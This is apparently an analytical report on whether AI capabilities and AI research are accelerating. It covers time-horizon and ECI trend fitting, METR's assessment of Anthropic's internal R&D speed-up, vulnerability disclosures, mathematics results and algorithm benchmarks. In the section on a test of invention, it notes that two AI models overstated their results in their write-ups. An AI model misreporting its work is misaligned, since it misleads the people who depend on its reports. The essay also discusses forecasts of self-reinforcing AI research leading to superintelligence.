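A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons moved through most of that easier range between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Correcting for this would reduce the estimated progress in that period and make the later acceleration look sharper.

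### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, in order to distinguish an abrupt change of pace in 2024 from a gradual acceleration. In the table, y is the score and t is time.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | It stays constant |
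| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A different a and b for each group | It changes once, possibly with a jump in scores |
| A line with at most one kink | The data determine whether there is a kink, and its date | It changes once or not at all |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | It rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount each year |
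| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | It rises at a speed that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | It rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at t₀ |

The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Because the time horizon was measured on a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve would mean that its growth rate was growing exponentially. The researchers tested forecasts six months ahead, moving the cutoff date forward one observation at a time. They prepared the data in four ways, for example by including only record-setting models or all the main releases from three large companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

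Three of the measures had accelerated since 2023. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For any one measure, though, several steadily accelerating curves predicted about as well. The separate lines also benefited from hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 couldn't have known that reasoning models would form a separate group.

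Scores on WeirdML did not accelerate, and a single straight line fitted them best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. The acceleration may therefore have been confined to work that companies trained for, mainly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

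If the separate lines are right, AI progress had a one-time jump and a one-time increase in pace, and has been steady since. The faster pace would last, but it would not keep rising each year, whereas the last five curves in the table all imply that it would.

### Models released since April

Epoch AI updated its separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models with scores from 1 September 2026. Record-setting reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line started in September 2024, 4.7 points above the other line, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

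The line in the table was fitted only to the reasoning models that had set records by March 2026, then extended to later dates. The table uses the September scores throughout because Epoch AI's updates slightly change the scores of older models.

| Date | Best model | ECI predicted by the line | Actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 161.7 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 161.1 | 162.5 |
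| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 164.2 | 162.5 |

The two new records were above the line, and then nearly three months passed without another. Each score is uncertain by roughly three points either way, so none of these gaps means much. The record rose 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. So far, these similar rates favour a single increase in pace over continuing acceleration. However, the data contain no GPT-6 model, and a slow acceleration could easily go undetected for two years. If the line continues, a record-setting model in early December 2026 should score about 169, with a 90 percent interval from 165 to 175.

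In the spring, some observers suspected that a new acceleration had begun, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the test case. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put the model on the ECI's existing trend, but that Anthropic's own version of the index showed six months of progress in two. He suggested checking whether the next one or two major models were also above the ECI trend. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were both above Epoch AI's updated trend line, but only by 1.6 and 0.5 points. On Anthropic's index, however, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

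Another exception comes from tests in which a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. *Think Fast*, a study with data from 2019 to April 2026, gave a median forecast that the time horizon on such tests could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Even the low end is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028. The estimate covers a single model on a test suite it has nearly mastered, but it is hard to reconcile with a steady trend on this measure.

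### The case for a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the time horizon was following an S-curve. They fitted the curve to 15 record-setting models and found that its inflection point, where growth in hours starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-curve also fitted the past data better than METR's exponential.

The better fit depended on minimising squared errors in minutes, whereas METR uses logarithms. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was nearly three hours, so in minutes, a 10 percent error on the later model counts for far more than getting the earlier one completely wrong. A few models from 2025 therefore determined most of the curve. METR objects that small differences in the early part of an S-curve can lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

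The forecast failed quickly. An S-curve's inflection point is halfway to its ceiling, and the best measured horizon in June 2025 was about an hour and a half, so the forecast implied a ceiling of only three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 and not among the 15 models, had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the old tasks and 5.3 hours on the new ones. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was wide, but GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about ten times the implied ceiling.

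Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, in which the horizon depends on a base ability multiplied by the effect of reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. This model agreed with METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's old seven-month trend, continued from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives a horizon of nearly six hours in July 2026. If reasoning was then halfway to its limit and base ability was close to its own, the model's ceiling was around 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon appears to be well past that too.

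These results count against the model's dates more than its underlying idea. Ge and colleagues presented the model as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and showed mathematically that several S-curves multiplied together can look exponential until the last one levels off. Progress would then depend on a new method arriving before the old one stops producing gains, much as in Kurzweil's chains of computing technologies. A one-week horizon doesn't show whether the next method will arrive in time.

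### One break and no break from the same experiments

Trends in AI capability depend heavily on the measure, as a newer benchmark shows. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose and interpret experiments, a skill they call experimental research taste. For each of eight machine-learning problems, the model under test proposes experiments, and a second AI, always the same one, writes the code and runs them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same rules, and the models are compared with the best human attempt.

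The researchers scored 20 models from 2023 to 2026 in two ways. The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given result divided by the computing time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares their final results, regardless of how long they took.

| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
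|---|---|---|
| Significant break? | Yes, on 11 December 2025 (p below 0.001) | No (p = 0.12) |
| Doubling time before the break | 14.0 months | 14.6 months throughout |
| Doubling time after the break | 3.0 months | 14.6 months throughout |

The first measure shows a sharp hockey stick, with a break that coincides with the release of GPT-5.2, but the second measure shows no break in the same runs.

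Diminishing returns can produce this difference. Suppose an expert reaches 90 percent of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that reaches 90 percent of that score after 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 0.5, because the expert got there in half the time. A model that matches the expert's final score after 40 hours has a multiplier of 1, so an 11 percent higher score doubles the multiplier. As models approach the flat end of the expert's curve, steady gains in final score can produce rapid gains in the compute multiplier.

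The compute multiplier is still useful to a laboratory short of chips, for which a doubling every three months would matter a great deal. But the trend after the break covers less than a year and depends on eight problems, and results vary greatly between problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, which is closer to real research, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant. They also found no experiment with a genuinely new component among the 540 submissions they classified, so the gains came from tuning, combining and adapting known methods.

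### What a point is worth

The ECI's deeper problem is that its points have no natural size. If the best models in four successive years score 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, and progress seems to accelerate. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives 0, 1, 1.6 and 2, and progress seems to slow down. All three scales rank the models in the same order, so the ranking alone gives no reason to prefer one scale.

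The ECI uses one such scale by assumption. Its formula treats a rise from 25 to 50 percent on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 75 to 90 percent. Another formula could fit the benchmark scores about as well but space the models differently. The results also depend on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions would be the same. They also say it is unclear what a given capability score means.

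Hours are a natural unit for the horizon, but how much better one model looks than another depends on whether gains are measured in time or in doublings. On the January estimates, the horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, an increase of 106 minutes in under four months. From GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it rose by only about 60 minutes. Yet the first increase is about half a doubling, while the second is more than ten doublings. Few people would say that AI improved more in those four months than in the previous six years, so the logarithmic scale seems more sensible. That choice still rests on a judgement about what counts as equal progress, which can't be derived from the data.

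A sudden kink in the scores is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a smooth curve is, because smooth rescalings such as squares and logarithms can't remove a sharp corner. For the scale to have produced the kink, the amount of progress that one point represents would have to change at exactly the level the best models had reached in 2024. This is possible, since test makers design new benchmarks around the models available at the time. If benchmarks from 2024 onwards were better at separating models with similar abilities, or concentrated on the skills that reasoning models had just acquired, the same real progress could raise scores by more.

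The ECI can't rule this out, because the two groups of models hardly overlap on the scale. Every record-setting non-reasoning model scored below 138, and every record-setting reasoning model scored above 136. The faster pace therefore coincides with both a new kind of model and a higher part of the scale. Comparing how fast both kinds improved across the same range of scores would separate the two explanations, but developers have largely stopped releasing leading models without reasoning.

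Some evidence doesn't depend on the choice of scale. In December 2024, o1 scored well above every earlier model, and any scale that preserves the ranking would also rank it first, although the size of its lead could change. The date when a model first passes a given test is also the same on every scale. Forecasters can avoid much of the dependence on scale by predicting these dates for a fixed set of tests, chosen before anyone knows which models will pass them.

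## Acceleration in AI research and in discoveries

Public test scores show what a model can do only after its developer releases it. By then, the developer may have been using that model, or a stronger one, for months. If AI is speeding up its own development, the first signs should be in the companies' internal data. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of its internal data.

### METR's study of Anthropic

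Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

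In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores unreleased models as well as public ones.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
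|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty within the main analysis. The second row shows how much the result depends on the choice of analysis, and the low end of its range is barely an acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress at the time, which would make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them less informative.

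Part of the rise could also be a one-time jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. On METR's own trend line, AECI now rises about 29 points a year, so the old pace was about 15.

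### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old pace, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Other explanations remain, such as a better training method that people found without much help from AI. The case that AI caused the acceleration depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including measures of intermediate steps in model development, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.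 METR says the redacted material included most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Outsiders can debate the AECI trend but can't check what caused it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access either. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

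Bot Mutiny also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration METR measured therefore came mostly from people working faster with AI, which limits what the 80 percent can mean.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with the automation of research as a plausible cause.

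In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate slightly under two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July.

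On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The statement is therefore a forecast by people who have seen the redacted data, not a second measurement that confirms METR's.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the observed figures already pass the test. Reasonable analyses give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, so the data can't show whether the true multiple is just above or just below two.

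### From merged code to research output

A different estimate is based on Anthropic's code output. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged (added to its shared codebase) eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this figure, METR researcher Thomas Kwa concluded that the uplift to Anthropic's researchers is plausibly more than twofold (*Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

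In the simplest version, research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, planning and writing:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β was 0.5 and AI helps only with code, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research.

The formula fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at one. Surprisingly, other values barely change the answer:

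| Elasticity | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have shifted their time to that work. To produce eight times as much code in fewer hours, they must have become 23 times as fast at coding, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, they will have shifted their time to coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same output. The two effects almost cancel when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to eight.

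The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa chose after asking people what seemed reasonable. The same eightfold rise would give 1.9 times the research if researchers had spent 30 percent of their time coding, and 4.3 times if they had spent 70 percent.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range, and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Some of the extra code may also have little value, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5.

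#### The labour needed to double progress

Cotra approaches the same quantity in reverse, asking how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Better models come from better algorithms and more training compute. If each supplied half of the old growth, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, a threefold speed-up from labour alone requires nine times as much labour.

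Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times faster, which requires four to nine times the labour. Sustaining that pace takes even more labour because each discovery makes the next one harder, and Cotra guesses that the multiple is currently about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

Kwa's figure is far too small to produce a doubling in this way. Under Cotra's assumptions, 2.8 times the labour makes algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and speeds up overall progress by only about a third. But Kwa's figure is from the spring and leaves out help with work other than coding, so the true uplift by autumn could be much higher. The acceleration may also be nearer METR's low figure of 1.3, or AI may have caused less of it than METR thinks.

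Self-reports can't close this gap. In the same 2025 trial, developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20 percent when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. *My picture of the present in AI* gave an outside estimate, from before the Mythos announcement, that research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI had sped up by only about 1.6 times.

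### A test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether AI models can invent better training methods, which is a different skill from coding faster. Two models were asked to find a method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

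Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and their training data already included the human method. The test is hard to repeat because published methods soon enter the training data of new models.

A single method is a small sample, but the result agrees with METR's finding that AI was not yet making the most important advances by itself. It is also compatible with a large speed-up. A researcher who has the idea and hands the engineering to AI could work several times as fast even if the AI never produces a good idea. The gains would then be limited by how quickly people can think of things worth trying.

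### Flaws found in software

Results outside the laboratories are easier to check. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used AI agents to collect and analyze public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, looking for a change of slope around January 2026. They warn that mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change is in security vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers could use. The fourth column converts the part-year counts to a yearly rate.

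| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Pace relative to 2025 | Marked as AI-related in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 46% |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 42% |
| Firefox (browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

The OpenSSL figure counts only confirmed AI discoveries, and another nine flaws came from people affiliated with AI companies or projects.

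These rises are far too large to be due to chance. In cURL, at least, low-severity flaws don't account for the whole increase, since their share fell from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36. But across the databases, serious flaws increased less than minor ones, and flaws that attackers are known to have used increased least. One database recorded 10 percent more of these flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of disclosed flaws rose 45 percent. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so that gap may narrow.

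It is less clear how much of the increase is due to AI. At Microsoft and Firefox, reports that credit AI account for little of it. Finders may not mention that they used AI, or companies may have spent more on ordinary searches because they feared attackers using AI.

Even if AI caused the whole rise in disclosures, the pace may not last. Old software contains a limited number of flaws, and much better search tools will find many of them at once. Disclosures would then fall back unless programmers kept adding new flaws or the tools kept improving.

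### Famous problems and solution rates

Mathematics has few good measures of progress. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers to the main preprint repository rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but more papers need not mean more discoveries. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that papers on the repository did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that errors in theorems had not become rarer since 2022.

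Lists of open problems written before AI could solve them are a better test. The mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 had 13 solutions dated from 2019 to 2025, a little under two a year. In the eight months or so after Green revised the list in December 2025, mathematicians and AI systems settled two more problems and half of a third. If the half counts as one, the total is three, and the old rate would produce at least that many in the same time a little over one time in ten. This list is therefore only weak evidence of an acceleration, even though AI contributed to two of the three.

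The much longer list of problems left by Paul Erdős shows a clearer rise in solutions in 2026, many of them credited to AI. But its solution dates are unreliable, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR could not explain. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry shows no acceleration, and its most recent solution was in 2024.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. METR had called the series of solutions to these problems too sparse to use, because it contained only one in 26 years. At that rate, the chance of two more within the next three and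 a half months was less than one in 10,000.

The rate has clearly changed, but two solutions are too few to measure by how much. Only four problems are left, so the new rate can't continue for more than a few months. The lists also overlap. Navier–Stokes is on Stephen Smale's 1998 list too, and the Riemann hypothesis is on both Smale's and David Hilbert's, so adding the lists together would count two results as five.

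Effort matters as well. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, which comes to about 100 years of work by a single agent. A company will put that much work into a famous problem, but not into thousands of ordinary ones. Measuring a rate of discovery would require a large set of problems chosen in advance, with the date of each solution and the money spent on each attempt, including failures.

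### No break in algorithms

Improvements to algorithms are measured numerically, so a break in the trend should be easy to see. METR found no break in seven series. One series tracks a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, and the five contributions credited to AI account for little of that. An AI system holds the newest acknowledged record in a similar contest for image recognition. It cut the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent, but earlier records had improved on their predecessors by as much.

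Better software has added about 50 rating points a year to the chess program Stockfish since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. No one has beaten the record in a contest to compress text from Wikipedia since October 2023. The latest improvement to the theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices came in 2024 and was slight.

The seven series are weaker evidence against a break than their number might suggest, because several have few observations. One, the speed of the optimisation software Gurobi, ends with the 2025 release, so it can't show a change in 2026. The authors still found the result puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved on the best known answer to all five optimisation problems they tried.

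Secrecy could explain part of the puzzle. AI companies have strong reasons to keep better training methods secret, and Anthropic has limited how much its public model Fable 5 will help with building leading language models. Progress in training could therefore be accelerating inside the companies while the public contests show no acceleration, which would reconcile METR's two studies. Secrecy is a poor explanation for chess programs, but people may have spent less on AI there, or the problems may suit it less.

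### One doubling or a continuing rise

Suppose Anthropic's progress really has doubled in speed. For the first year, a single lasting doubling looks the same as a self-reinforcing acceleration. This table shows cumulative progress in both cases, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

| Years since the change | Rate doubles once | Rate doubles again every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
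| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 30 |

METR's faster period covers only one year, so any claim about the later rows has to come from an argument about causes.

Cotra argues that the cause of the doubling should get stronger, because better models speed up researchers, who then build better models sooner. A simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. The speed-up was also larger than some forecasters expected. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

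In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist interprets the same break as the result of Anthropic adopting a kind of training that OpenAI had adopted earlier. The leading ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's scores did not. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, and it took the lead from OpenAI. On this reading, each company doubled its pace once, and the industry's pace has not doubled twice. Nobody credited AI assistance for the first doubling, because coding agents were still too weak.

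This explains why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. It also fits public ECI scores, which rose about as fast after GPT-5 as in the year before it. But these scores leave out the strongest internal models, and METR, which saw data on how those models were trained, still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. Both explanations could be partly right. Reasoning training may have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance may have sustained it since.

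Tom Davidson, one of the economists who modelled explosive growth from automated research, is now much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without more chips (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). A twofold speed-up from extra labour is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power blocks all such gains. It doesn't show that labour can double the speed again, because the shortage may limit progress later. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger models, which need more training compute.

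The staff reports give a rough check on how strong the loop is. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself if research effort rises by about 15 percent for each ECI point. Anthropic staff estimated their uplift as fourfold in March 2026 and about twelvefold in the autumn. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models gained about 18 points in between, so the uplift grew about 6 percent per point. At the slower pace of the public index, it grew about 12 percent per point, which is still below the 15 percent threshold.

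Both figures are below the 15 percent threshold, even if the staff are right about their own productivity. But the threshold is only about 7 percent if algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, as some estimates suggest, and Anthropic redacted its true rate of algorithmic progress.

New data may help to distinguish between the explanations. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a month after OpenAI published its own. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before it is trained to reason. If reasoning training caused Anthropic's acceleration, the trend in AECI should bend in late 2025 and the trend in pretraining loss should not. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also proposed to report how much of its research is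 done by AI and to have outside evaluators check the figures.

AECI scores will show whether the pace is steady or rising, though not immediately. At a steady 29 points a year, Anthropic's best model would gain 14.5 points in six months. If the pace instead rose smoothly and doubled within a year, the best model would gain about 17 points in those six months, and the difference would be no larger than the uncertainty in a typical ECI score. After a full year, the gains would be 29 and 42 points, a gap that should be visible even in a noisy index.
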